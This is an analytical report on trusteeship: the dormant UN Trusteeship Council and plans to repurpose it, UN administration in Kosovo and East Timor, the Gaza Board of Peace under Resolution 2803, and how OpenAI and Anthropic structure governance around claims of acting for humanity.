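An apology from the Trusteeship Council would acknowledge that the United Nations had a duty to the islanders, separate from that of the United States, and that the Council had failed in it. It would not fund any of the Tribunal's awards. OHCHR asks only that states "consider steps". An apology on behalf of the whole United Nations might also let the United States avoid making its own.

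On 7 October the Human Rights Council agreed without a vote to continue its technical help to the Marshall Islands. Samoa introduced the resolution on behalf of eight Pacific states, five of which were once trust territories or include a former one. Samoa's ambassador, Nella Pepe Tavita-Levy, said that the Marshallese "did not ask to be placed under the UN trusteeship" (PINA's *Pacific backs Marshall Islands nuclear justice push* (2026)). By early December 2026 the Trusteeship Council had apparently still not publicly answered the Marshall Islands.

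## The suspended Trusteeship Council and proposals to make it guardian of the global commons

The Trusteeship Council has had little to do since 1994 except elect its officers. Several governments, an international commission and two UN secretaries-general have proposed that it look after the "global commons", the parts of the world that belong to no state, such as the high seas, the atmosphere and outer space. Some would also make it a trustee for people not yet born.

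### Running out of territories

By the end of 1962 only Nauru, New Guinea and the American-run Pacific islands were still trust territories. By the end of 1990 only Palau remained.

A dispute over nuclear weapons delayed Palau's independence. Its constitution banned them unless three quarters of voters approved an exception, and the United States wanted a compact of free association that would admit ships that might carry them. Between 1983 and 1990 the compact won a majority in seven votes, but never the required three quarters. In 1992 voters lowered the threshold to a simple majority, and the next year 68 per cent approved the compact. Palau became independent on 1 October 1994.

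That May, the Trusteeship Council had already dropped the rule requiring it to meet every year. It suspended its work on 1 November, according to the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council* page. It can still meet if it or its president decides to, or at the request of the General Assembly, the Security Council or a majority of its own members. The Assembly could therefore call a meeting about the Marshall Islands even if the Council's members did not want one.

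The Security Council ended the Palau trusteeship on 10 November 1994 by 15 votes to none. The UN Security Council's *3455th Meeting* (1994) records that the meeting took 25 minutes. The British delegate said that the United States had honoured the trust placed in it. Nobody from Palau spoke, and no speaker mentioned the nuclear tests. Jean-Bernard Mérimée of France, which then held the presidency of the Trusteeship Council, explained why that council's members had suspended it instead of asking for its abolition. He said that a body that rarely met would cost almost nothing, and that keeping it meant "not closing any doors for the future". The secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, had recommended abolition that year.

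### Why it is hard to close or change

The Charter makes the Trusteeship Council one of the UN's six principal organs and limits its powers to trust territories, so members would have to amend the Charter to abolish it or give it power over anything else. Under Article 108, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly's members and ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Members have amended the Charter only three times, to enlarge the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council and to adjust a related voting rule.

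Article 109 offers another way to start. Two thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call a conference to review the Charter, at which each state would have one vote (Ryan 2026, *Reviewing the UN Charter*). The five permanent members cannot veto the conference, but its amendments would take effect only if all five ratified them.

The same five states are now the Trusteeship Council's only members. The Assembly elected other members only to balance the states that administered trust territories, and no state now has any to administer.

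*A new trustee for the global commons*, an article in SDG Action, suggests that the UN Charter might already leave room for this new purpose, because Article 85 refers to trusteeship agreements for "areas", not "territories". This reading is hard to accept. The drafters needed the word "areas" because a strategic area could be only part of a trust territory. Everything that Article 77 allows states to place under trusteeship is a territory. The aims in Article 76 also assume inhabitants who can advance towards self-government, and the high seas have none.

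The General Assembly could set up an advisory forum on the commons without amending the Charter, just as it created the Human Rights Council in 2006. Using the Trusteeship Council would mostly add the status of a principal organ and a ready-made chamber. Most supporters of the idea don't discuss whether those advantages justify a Charter amendment.

### What the proposals would put in trust

In 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the UN treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind, which no state could claim. Guido de Marco, a Maltese foreign minister who presided over the General Assembly in 1990–91, wanted the Trusteeship Council to hold that heritage in trust. He still argued for this as Malta's president in the *First Arvid Pardo memorial lecture*, where he called the renewed Council a guardian of future generations.

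In June 1995 Malta asked the Assembly to put the Council's future on its agenda. The Assembly noted the proposal and invited written comments by 31 May 1996 (UN General Assembly's *Review of the Role of the Trusteeship Council* (1995)). The replies fitted into a 17-page report, the United Nations' *Review of the role of the Trusteeship Council* (1996), so most of the organisation's 185 members evidently did not feel strongly enough to write.

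In 1995, the Commission on Global Governance, an independent group led by the Swedish politician Ingvar Carlsson and the Guyanese diplomat Shridath Ramphal, made the most ambitious proposal. According to *Ensuring United Nations Trusteeship of the Global Commons*, the Commission reasoned that the Council had finished its work on decolonisation and that the commons now needed trusteeship "in the collective interest of humanity". The Commission wanted the Council to administer environmental treaties and refer economic and security questions to the UN bodies that dealt with them.

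Maurice Strong, the Canadian who had organised the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, was a member of the Commission. In *Post-Rio Sustainable Development and the Summit*, he also argued for a new role for the Council. In 1997 Strong coordinated UN reform for the new secretary-general, Kofi Annan, whose reform plan that July included a milder version of the idea.

Annan restated the proposal in a two-page note, the United Nations' *A new concept of trusteeship* (1998). He thought the UN had many bodies dealing with parts of the environment but no high-level forum that could consider the environment as a whole over the long term. The Council would provide one and connect governments with civil society, without overlapping with existing bodies. Annan left the details to a task force chaired by the head of the UN Environment Programme. The task force's main job, according to the United Nations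 (1998), was to strengthen and restructure that programme and the UN's agency for human settlements. The 1999 reforms that followed created a yearly forum of environment ministers and a group to coordinate UN agencies, but left the Trusteeship Council unchanged.

| Proposal | Held in trust | For whom | What the Council would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malta, 1990s | The common heritage of mankind, such as the deep seabed, and shared environmental concerns | Humanity, including future generations | Watch over the commons and coordinate existing bodies |
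| Commission on Global Governance, 1995 | The atmosphere, outer space, the oceans beyond national waters and the environment that supports life | Humanity, including future generations | Administer environmental treaties |
| Annan, 1997 | The global environment, oceans, atmosphere and outer space | All mankind | Discuss long-term trends and give policy guidance |
| António Guterres, 2021 | No fixed list; mainly the long-term interests of people not yet born | Succeeding generations | Discuss and advise |

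By 2005 Annan had changed his mind and recommended abolishing the Council. That September the heads of state and government at the UN's World Summit agreed. They noted that the Council "no longer meets and has no remaining functions" and said that members should delete the Charter's chapter on it, along with references to it in the separate chapter on the trusteeship system. This would have kept the trusteeship system in the Charter without a body to supervise it. No amendment followed. Governments were deadlocked over enlarging the Security Council, and probably saw little point in amending the Charter for such a minor change.

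Guterres, then secretary-general, revived the idea in 2021. In the United Nations report *Our Common Agenda*, he invited states to consider making the Council available as a "multi-stakeholder body", one that includes companies, campaigners and others as well as governments. It would act on behalf of future generations and advise on the global commons and worldwide risks. He added that any decision about the UN's main organs belonged to member states. He also proposed a special envoy for future generations, a post that would not require changing the Charter.

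*Repurposing the Trusteeship Council*, a paper from the interfaith Parliament of the World's Religions, supported Guterres and also called for a Charter amendment under which the Council would act "as trustee for and in the best interests of future generations". The amendment would have created a legal duty, whereas Guterres had offered states a place to talk. The Parliament sent the proposal to the negotiators of the Pact for the Future, the agreement that was to turn *Our Common Agenda* into commitments.

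### The Pact for the Future and after

Guterres's own proposals had become more modest by then. A United Nations policy brief of 2023 listed an envoy, better forecasting, a declaration on future generations and "a dedicated intergovernmental forum". States could create such a forum without changing the Trusteeship Council.

The UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), which world leaders adopted that September, gave the Trusteeship Council no new role. A declaration attached to the Pact commits states to consider future generations in their decisions, and provides for a high-level meeting of the General Assembly to review progress during the session starting in September 2028. States therefore retained the idea of representing future people at the UN, but they kept the work in the General Assembly, which they already controlled, and committed themselves to very little.

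Since 2025 a shortage of money has dominated UN reform, and Guterres has concentrated on cutting costs and merging agencies. Some campaigners still see an opening for larger changes. *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter* (2026), an article by Justin Haner, argues that the world is at last moving to update the Charter. Ryan is less hopeful about amendments but thinks a review conference could still matter, because it would let the wider membership say publicly what it wants and put pressure on the five permanent members. A conference could discuss the Trusteeship Council, but that topic would have to compete for attention with the Security Council, which far more governments want to change.

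### Beneficiaries who cannot complain

People in the trust territories could contradict their trustees. Samoans signed petitions, and the Meru sent Kirilo Japhet to the UN in New York. As guardian of the global commons, the Council could claim to speak for future generations, the atmosphere and the oceans, none of which could dispute what it said on their behalf.

Supporters can answer that this is the reason to appoint a trustee. The law has long provided guardians for infants and others who cannot speak for themselves, and some countries have extended the idea to future generations. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines let a group of children challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and generations unborn. Since 2016 Wales has had a commissioner for future generations, who can make recommendations to public bodies but cannot overrule them.

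These arrangements work, to the extent that they do, because the guardian is separate from the officials who make decisions and a third party can judge between them. None of the UN proposals for the Council clearly provides for both. The Commission on Global Governance suggested a panel of independent people to receive petitions, but the panel was for cases where people's security was in danger, and the Commission did not attach it to the trusteeship of the commons.

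Deciding what future people need is also a problem. Global Issues' *Is it Time to Create a UN Political Body for Climate Change?* (2021) points out that most of them will be born in poorer countries, so taking their interests seriously would require wealthy countries to give up large amounts of resources. A council could easily agree that the future matters but repeat the familiar split between rich and poor countries over who should pay.

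### The trustees

Under the present rules, the trustees would be the five permanent members of the Security Council. Three of them, China, the United States and Russia, are among the four largest emitters of greenhouse gases. They would have a conflict of interest over the atmosphere similar to that of Nauru's trustees, who bought the phosphate they were supposed to protect for the Nauruans.

An amendment could change the Council's membership, and most of the proposals assume wider participation. Broader membership would help the Council's legitimacy, but the largest powers would have to ratify the loss of their own control. Leaving them out would not solve the problem, because the commons cannot be protected without their cooperation.

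The word "trusteeship" is another difficulty because it reminds many states of their former rulers. Bharat Desai, an international lawyer at Jawaharlal Nehru University in New Delhi, thinks the idea is still usable despite its history. He argues for reviving the "spirit and essence" of the sacred trust with a new mandate, under which the Council would be trustee of the global environment and the commons for present and future generations. His argument has some force for the high seas and outer space, where nobody lives and a trustee would not be governing anyone. It is weaker for the atmosphere, because protecting the climate means changing what people burn, farm and build inside their own countries. Governments that remember colonial rule have reason to ask who would decide on those changes.

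### Consent

The League and the United Nations supervised territories only where the governing state had accepted it, and South Africa refused UN supervision for decades. SDG Action's article calls for a Council that acts instead of deliberating, and says that no nation should exempt itself from agreed action in its domestic policies, but it does not explain what would happen to a nation that did. Annan and Guterres avoided this problem by proposing only discussion and advice, which states could ignore.

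Even existing UN supervision faces opposition. On 15 October 2026 the United States called for an end to the UN's Special Committee on Decolonisation, a 29-state body that the Assembly created in 1961. It reviews the 17 territories still on the UN's list of those without self-government. The American delegate, Tammy Bruce, said the committee had "outlived its original purpose", since more than 80 former colonies had joined the UN, and called its regional visits "junkets". Her best example, reported in Velez Gonzalez's *United States calls for ending UN decolonization committee, citing Puerto Rico hearings* (2026), was Puerto Rico. The Assembly took the island off the list in 1953, but the committee still holds hearings on it every year, and Cuba, Nicaragua and Russia sponsored this year's resolution. The complaint about the committee's politics is fair, though over 70 organisations and individuals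 chose to testify in June. But it doesn't justify ending hearings for Guam, which is still on the list and governed by the United States. The Assembly's Fourth Committee passed its resolution on Guam the same day by 150 votes to 2. PINA's *U.S targets UN decolonisation, silence may signal acceptance* (2026) reports that Guam's governor's office accepted that the decolonisation committee's procedures were open to discussion, but said that whether Guam's people should lose the forum before deciding their own status was "another matter entirely".

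### Treaties that already do the work

States have also built other institutions for the commons since Pardo's speech. The International Seabed Authority came into being on 16 November 1994, six days after the Security Council ended the Palau trusteeship. Under the law of the sea convention, rights in the minerals of the deep seabed belong to mankind as a whole, and the Authority acts on mankind's behalf. This is close to what Malta wanted for the seabed, and the Authority has powers over mining that no version of the Trusteeship Council would have had. A newer treaty, in force since January 2026, covers marine life on the high seas. Other treaties cover the climate, biodiversity, Antarctica and outer space.

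SDG Action's article cites the number of institutions as a reason to use the Council. On climate alone it lists bodies in Geneva, Nairobi, Bonn, Montreal and New York, and it calls for one forum with enough authority to bring them together. Coordination is lacking, because a treaty body for fish or forests has little reason to consider the whole. But each treaty has its own members, and they have not agreed to take direction from anyone else. The Commission's plan to have the Council administer the treaties would therefore have needed their consent as well as a Charter amendment. Annan's plan would have avoided this conflict by giving the Council no authority over the treaties, but that makes it harder to see how the Council would have coordinated them.

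Existing institutions struggle to constrain powerful states, and a repurposed Trusteeship Council would too. The United States never joined the International Seabed Authority, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining the seabed beyond national waters. A seat on the Council would not oblige the United States to end this policy.

In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that all states have a common interest in protecting commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas, and that each owes its duties to protect the climate to all the others. A state can therefore object to another's conduct without proving special damage. Ethiopia and Liberia could not do this for the people of South West Africa in 1966. But a state can sue only if the other state accepts the Court's jurisdiction, and of the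 Trusteeship Council's five members, only the United Kingdom accepts it generally, with exceptions.

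## Kosovo, East Timor and Gaza: international rule without the Trusteeship Council

In 1999, five years after the Trusteeship Council suspended its work, the United Nations took over the government of Kosovo and then East Timor. The Security Council set up both administrations by resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace, and neither place became a trust territory. In 2025 the Council also passed a resolution approving an outside administration for Gaza, but the UN would not run it.

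A Security Council resolution is much quicker to arrange than a trusteeship agreement, but it leaves out the questionnaires, petitions and visiting missions that came with trusteeship.

### Governors with full powers

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with a mostly Albanian population. After NATO bombing drove out Serbian forces in June 1999, the head of the UN mission there, UNMIK, held all legislative and executive authority. He could make a law by signing it and could dismiss any official, including a judge.

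East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975, voted for independence in August 1999, and militias backed by the Indonesian army then wrecked much of the country. That October the Security Council gave a UN administrator, Sérgio Vieira de Mello, much the same powers as his colleague in Kosovo. But he knew the inhabitants wanted independence, because almost four fifths of voters had just chosen it. Timorese leaders soon complained that he consulted them without letting them govern, and in 2000 he brought several into his cabinet. East Timor became independent in May 2002.

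In both territories UN staff were immune from the local courts unless the UN waived their immunity. Someone with a grievance could ask the UN for compensation or go to an ombudsperson, who could investigate but not give orders. East Timor's ombudsperson worked without a regulation defining the office's powers. Kosovo's ombudsperson, the Polish lawyer Marek Nowicki, protested in 2002 that UN rule had put people outside the human rights system that the UN promoted everywhere else. In 2006 UNMIK removed itself from the ombudsperson's jurisdiction and created a Human Rights Advisory Panel to hear complaints against the mission.

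### Lead in the camps at Mitrovica

The panel's best-known case concerned Roma, Ashkali and Egyptians, three minorities whom many Albanians accused of siding with the Serbs. In June 1999 Albanians destroyed the Roma quarter of Mitrovica, a town in northern Kosovo, and its roughly 8,000 residents fled. About 600 of them ended up in camps near the Trepča lead smelter and its waste heaps. Berisha and Lindstrom (2024), in *From Discrimination to Accountability*, write that UN officials meant the camps to last 45 to 90 days. The last one closed in 2012.

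UNMIK knew about the lead. It shut the smelter in August 2000 and commissioned a report, which recommended regular testing, treatment for children and pregnant women, and a move to safer ground. UNMIK then apparently did nothing for three years, and it did not tell the residents about the risks the report had found. After a four-year-old girl died in 2004, the World Health Organization found that 80 per cent of the camps' soil was unsafe and told UNMIK to evacuate children and pregnant women immediately. UNMIK moved many families only in 2006, to a former army barracks that also had lead in its soil.

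In 2008, 138 residents, about half of them children, complained to the panel. UNMIK then changed the rules so that the panel could not take cases that might go through the UN's own compensation process, and the panel had to drop this one. In 2011 the UN's lawyers refused to pay compensation, arguing that the residents were asking for a review of how UNMIK had carried out its mandate. The panel then reopened the case.

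In February 2016 the Human Rights Advisory Panel (2016) found that UNMIK had violated the residents' right to life and subjected them to inhuman and degrading treatment. It also found that the failure to move them was discriminatory, and recommended a public apology and compensation. UNMIK's head, Zahir Tanin, expressed "regret" for the residents' poor health and passed their claims to headquarters. In the same announcement, UNMIK (2016) reminded editors that the panel was "not a tribunal but an advisory body".

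In 2017 the UN set up a trust fund for voluntary contributions from states. The money was meant for projects to help the three communities in general, not to compensate the people who had lived in the camps. The Society for Threatened Peoples, a German campaign group, wrote to the secretary-general about his response that June (Society for Threatened Peoples' *Letter to the Secretary General* (2017)). Five years later, no state had contributed. Berisha and Lindstrom conclude that the UN had carried out none of the panel's recommendations on redress. They campaign for the victims, but the UN itself created the panel they rely on.

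UNMIK had to house people in an emergency, which might have excused a few months in a bad place, but not nine years under its control. The panel established the facts, which the Trusteeship Council failed to do for Cameroon. But the UN wrote the panel's rules, was the defendant in every case, and decided whether to comply.

### Resolution 2803

The war in Gaza began with Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, and a ceasefire took effect two years later. On 17 November 2025 the UN Security Council endorsed President Donald Trump's twenty-point plan for the territory in *Resolution 2803 (2025)*, by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution welcomed a "Board of Peace" as Gaza's transitional administration and authorised an international force to secure and demilitarise the territory. A committee of "technocratic, apolitical" Palestinians from Gaza would run daily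 services under the Board. The Board would stay in charge until the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, completed a reform programme and could take over securely.

The plan named Trump as chairman. The Board's charter, which does not mention Gaza, gives him far more power than any single person had under the mandates. Magid (2026), in *Full text*, printed the version sent with the invitations. Only states the chairman invites can join, and their membership lasts up to three years unless he renews it or they pay more than $1 billion in the first year. Majority decisions need his approval. He picks the executive board, can veto its decisions, and has the final word on what the charter means. He leaves office only if he resigns or if the executive board unanimously finds him incapable.

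| | League mandates (Article 22) | UN trusteeship (Chapters XII and XIII) | Gaza (resolution 2803) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | A state | A state, or the UN itself | A board of invited states under Trump |
| End date | None | None | 31 December 2027, unless the Security Council decides otherwise |
| Political goal | Independence, for Class A only | Self-government or independence | Possible conditions for a "pathway" to statehood |
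| Inhabitants' wishes | A principal consideration in choosing Class A mandatories | Relevant to each territory's future | The plan recognises statehood as Palestinians' aspiration |
| Reports | Yearly | Yearly, answering a questionnaire | Every six months, with no questionnaire |
| Who examines them | A commission of experts, then the League Council | The Trusteeship Council, or the Security Council for strategic areas | The Security Council |
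| Complaints from inhabitants | In writing, under rules added in 1923 | In writing or in person | No procedure |
| Inspection | None | Visiting missions | No procedure |

The resolution makes an important improvement on both older systems by setting an end date for the Board, and any permanent member of the Security Council can block an extension. Reports are also twice as frequent. But no independent body has the job of questioning the Board about them, and the United States can veto any Security Council decision that criticises the Board.

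The test of readiness is vaguer than the five published conditions that the League applied to Iraq in 1931. Chatham House's explainer *What is Security Council Resolution 2803* (2025) concludes that the United States, the Board and to some extent Israel seem to be the judges of the Palestinian Authority's reforms. Even if they find the reforms sufficient, the resolution says only that conditions "may finally be in place" for a pathway to statehood. This is hard to reconcile with the General Assembly's 1960 declaration against delaying independence for lack of preparation.

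The plan calls for a special economic zone and private investment, but neither it nor the resolution bars Board members from profiting from Gaza's reconstruction. The Board says it has adopted financial controls with the World Bank's help. The Bank is also "limited trustee" of the reconstruction fund, a role that concerns the donors' money.

### What the Board had done by December 2026

The Palestinian committee, led by Ali Shaath, first met in Cairo on 15 January 2026, and the Board of Peace launched in Davos a week later. The Board's first report to the Security Council, *Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2026), lists twenty-eight member states, including Israel. The United States is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. Palestine is not a member, and none of the fourteen people listed on the Board's *Gaza Executive Board*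 page is Palestinian.

The report, dated 15 May, credits the ceasefire with the return of all the hostages and a rise of more than 70 per cent in the aid distributed. Donors had pledged $17 billion, against an estimated need of $71.4 billion over ten years. But most people in Gaza were still living in tents or makeshift shelters, ceasefire violations occurred almost daily, and the committee could not enter the areas Hamas controlled. The Board called Hamas's refusal to disarm the main obstacle.

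In late July Trump announced a "HISTORIC" agreement for Hamas to disarm. Israel rejected the plan. The Board replied that it did not yet need Israel's acceptance, because the agreement was between the Board and Hamas (Nerozzi, 2026, *Board of Peace undeterred by Israel's rejection of peace plan*). On 26 August Nickolay Mladenov, the former UN envoy who runs the Board's work on Gaza, told the Security Council that Israeli strikes were preserving the conditions that had produced the October 2023 attack (Anzalone, 2026, *Board of Peace Chief Blasts Israel For Ignoring Gaza Truce*).

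In its second report, in November, the Board blamed both sides and warned that Gazans faced "another winter in tents and rubble" (quoted in Lee and Amiri, 2026, *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza*). Israel was restricting supplies and had still not let the committee in to start work. Cornwell (2026, *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas*) reported that the ceasefire had stopped major fighting but the rest of the plan had effectively stalled.

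Israel agreed at the end of the month to admit a first "pilot" of the international force, after months of American pressure. Israel's foreign minister said the troops would come from Morocco and Uganda, but Israel gave no date, according to an Associated Press story published by Naharnet, *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan* (2026).

The Board had formal authority over Gaza for a year but governed almost none of it, so it is too early to judge how it rules. Its reports have been franker than most that the mandatories sent to Geneva, and it has publicly criticised one of its own members. But the reports have mostly covered the conduct of Israel and Hamas, not the Board's own. Once the committee starts work, people in Gaza will have no established way to tell the Security Council that the Board's account of its own conduct is wrong.

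### Is it lawful?

Ralph Wilde, a professor of international law at University College London, wrote a book on international administration and argued the Arab League's case on Palestine before the International Court of Justice. In Middle East Eye's *UN resolution on Gaza imposes 'illegal trusteeship' over Palestinians* (2025), he calls colonial trusteeship a "self-serving sham" that treated whole peoples as children. He argues that it was repudiated when colonised peoples won the right of self-determination after 1945. That right is a peremptory norm, which no state or treaty may override, and the Charter requires the Security Council to respect international law. Wilde concludes that the Council exceeded its powers and that its authorisation of the Board is void. He adds that even Palestinian consent would not make the arrangement lawful, because Israel's unlawful use of force would have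 coerced it.

The last step goes rather far, because it would leave Palestinians unable to accept a temporary outside administration while the occupation lasted, even if they wanted one. East Timor also suggests that outside rule can serve self-determination when the people have already chosen independence and the administrator is there to deliver it.

*The Security Council as Architect* (Southey, 2025) shows that this defence does not help the Board much. Nobody in Gaza voted for this administration, and Southey describes the Board as a gatekeeper that decides whether Palestinians are ready. The International Court had already said in July 2024 that their right to self-determination could not depend on negotiations with Israel, and that Gaza, the West Bank and East Jerusalem were a single territory. The resolution adds new conditions and covers Gaza alone. Southey also doubts that the Security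 Council may give such powers to a body outside the UN without keeping proper oversight. UNMIK and the East Timor mission at least answered to the secretary-general.

The resolution's supporters base their case on the war. Chatham House explains that many of the states asked to send troops insisted on a UN mandate, and that without one, a foreign force controlling Gaza might legally count as an occupying army, which is not allowed to remake a territory's government. Eight mostly Arab and Muslim states, including Egypt, Qatar and Indonesia, backed the American draft. Sierra Leone told the Security Council that it could not "extinguish, suspend or condition" the Palestinians' right, but voted for the resolution to protect the ceasefire. *UN Security Council Resolution 2803 and the Comprehensive Plan*, from the Israeli research institute JCFA, describes the resolution as a chance for Palestinians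 to rebuild and govern without Hamas, with safeguards for Israel's security.

The Palestinian Authority welcomed the resolution's adoption, according to EBU Spotlight's *UN Security Council backs Trump's plan for 'New Gaza'* (2025), and Russia cited the Authority's position as a reason for not vetoing it. This support mattered politically but was not legal consent. The United States had avoided requesting a formal invitation because that would have implied that Palestine was a sovereign state. The Authority also lost control of Gaza to Hamas in 2007, and Palestinians have not elected a parliament since 2006.

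Support among the eight states has since weakened. Indonesia agreed in February 2026 to send troops, but by October it had paused its participation. That month Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, was in Jakarta urging Indonesia not to legitimise the Board, according to the strongly pro-Palestinian Gaza Herald's *Albanese Exposes Trump’s Gaza "Board of Peace" as Neocolonial Facade* (2026).

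The supporters have a good case for the ceasefire, the aid and a force with a UN mandate. Trump's influence over Israel is also an advantage, since no UN committee could have got the force admitted. But the Security Council could have had all this and still included a complaints procedure, an inspection and a published test for the Palestinian Authority, and it could still add them. The Board's authority in Gaza runs out on 31 December 2027, and under its charter the organisation dissolves on the same day unless the chairman renews it by 21 November.

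## Companies that say they develop AI for humanity's benefit

The mandates, the trust territories and the Board of Peace all rested on decisions by states. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, gave themselves the task of developing artificial intelligence on humanity's behalf, without any state asking them to. Both set up unusual legal structures to hold themselves to that task.

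### OpenAI's duty to humanity

OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders had thought a charity was the best way to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter borrows a term from trust law: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests before their own. OpenAI also promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, and to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". If a project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing and help it, though OpenAI itself decides whether a project qualifies.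 A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

In 2019 OpenAI, a charity, set up a company to raise money from investors and capped their returns. By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to end the charity's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, could object because they oversee charities on the public's behalf. The Not For Private Gain campaign, which included former OpenAI employees and legal scholars, urged them to object in *An Open Letter*. It argued that the public were OpenAI's beneficiaries and that giving up control would break the charity's duty to them. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of the plan, saying that it had listened to civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

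The restructuring went ahead in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and owns 26 per cent of it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the main terms of California's agreement with OpenAI: the foundation appoints and removes all the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

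The attorneys general also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who did not also sit on the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, about a month before the deadline.

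Not For Private Gain counts twenty requirements that the attorneys general can enforce. Its comparison of OpenAI before and after the restructuring is fairly balanced. OpenAI kept the Charter, including the promise to help a rival, and the commitment to a majority of independent directors. But the charity lost its right to govern any AGI that OpenAI develops, which is serious because AGI is the reason the charity exists.

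OpenAI's wording has changed too. Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that its tax filing for 2024 no longer described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Gioino (2026) links the missing safety language to the investors now on the board. The missing phrase about financial return is more significant than the loss of "safely", which probably matters less than it seems because the Charter's mission sentence never contained the word and the Charter's safety commitments remain. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, compares OpenAI to a friend who lectures everyone about veganism, then orders a steak and says that saving humanity may not require a vegan diet.

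### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The buyers got very little control, as the table shows.

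| Class of share | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the other three directors |
| A | Public investors, and the founders themselves | The remaining 49.9 per cent |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
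| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |

Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company, who can weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders'. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in place that October, when the fifth seat was empty: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

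The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found in the company's certificate of incorporation that the Trust also receives advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

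In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority of the board. One of them resigned the next month, and the seat was still vacant in early October. That left the board with three Trust directors and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat.

The founders' share loses its power after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. The Trust's share has no end date, but others can override it. Under the original terms, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to grow over time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the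 share filing, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for some power to correct the trustees. It called the Trust an experiment, and five people whom nobody could overrule might go wrong as badly as any board. But most of the people who hold this power own shares in the company, and the 2023 account says the power safeguards stockholders' interests. The terms have also been hard to check. In October both loops and Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, complained that the rules governing the Trust were secret.

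### Writers who compare AI with colonial rule

The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct, so that it would protect people even after it became smarter than them. In *The Silicon Conquistadors*, Lobo, a lawyer and ethicist, replies that this could turn into "benign colonialism". He cites the boarding schools of Canada and Australia, which harmed indigenous children by replacing their culture with a Western education. He adds that a desire for self-determination is bound to clash with maternal care, as it did when Latin America rebelled against "Mother Spain".

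The example is a good one because many of the people who ran those schools thought they were helping. Lobo's overlord is a machine rather than a company, but Lobo points out that its developers would code in their own idea of what is benign.

An essay from Chatham House warns that AI imposed from outside could become digital colonialism in Africa, because American systems reflect American ideas about the individual and Chinese systems reflect Chinese ideas about social control. It also calls the European Union's AI law paternalistic, since African states may have to follow it to sell in Europe. The essay treats African values as more uniform than they are, but its objection to outsiders writing the rules is strong.

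Neither company seems to have answered the colonial comparison. The closest OpenAI's Charter comes to a reply is its promise to avoid concentrating power and to help create a global community that works on AGI's challenges together. Neither Lobo nor Chatham House discusses mandates or trusteeship, so the comparison that follows is this report's own.

### Six questions for each trustee

| Question | Mandates and trust territories | OpenAI | Anthropic |
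|---|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the trustee? | The victorious Allies; later, agreements with the UN | OpenAI's founders set up the charity, whose directors choose their successors | Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors |
| Who are the beneficiaries? | The inhabitants | All of humanity | Humanity in the long term |
| How can they complain? | By petition | To two attorneys general, who need not act | No published procedure |
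| Who inspects? | The Permanent Mandates Commission, from Geneva; later, UN visiting missions | The foundation's safety committee and the attorneys general | The board and its safety committee |
| Does the trustee profit? | Often | The foundation owns 26 per cent | The trustees do not; the founders and staff do |
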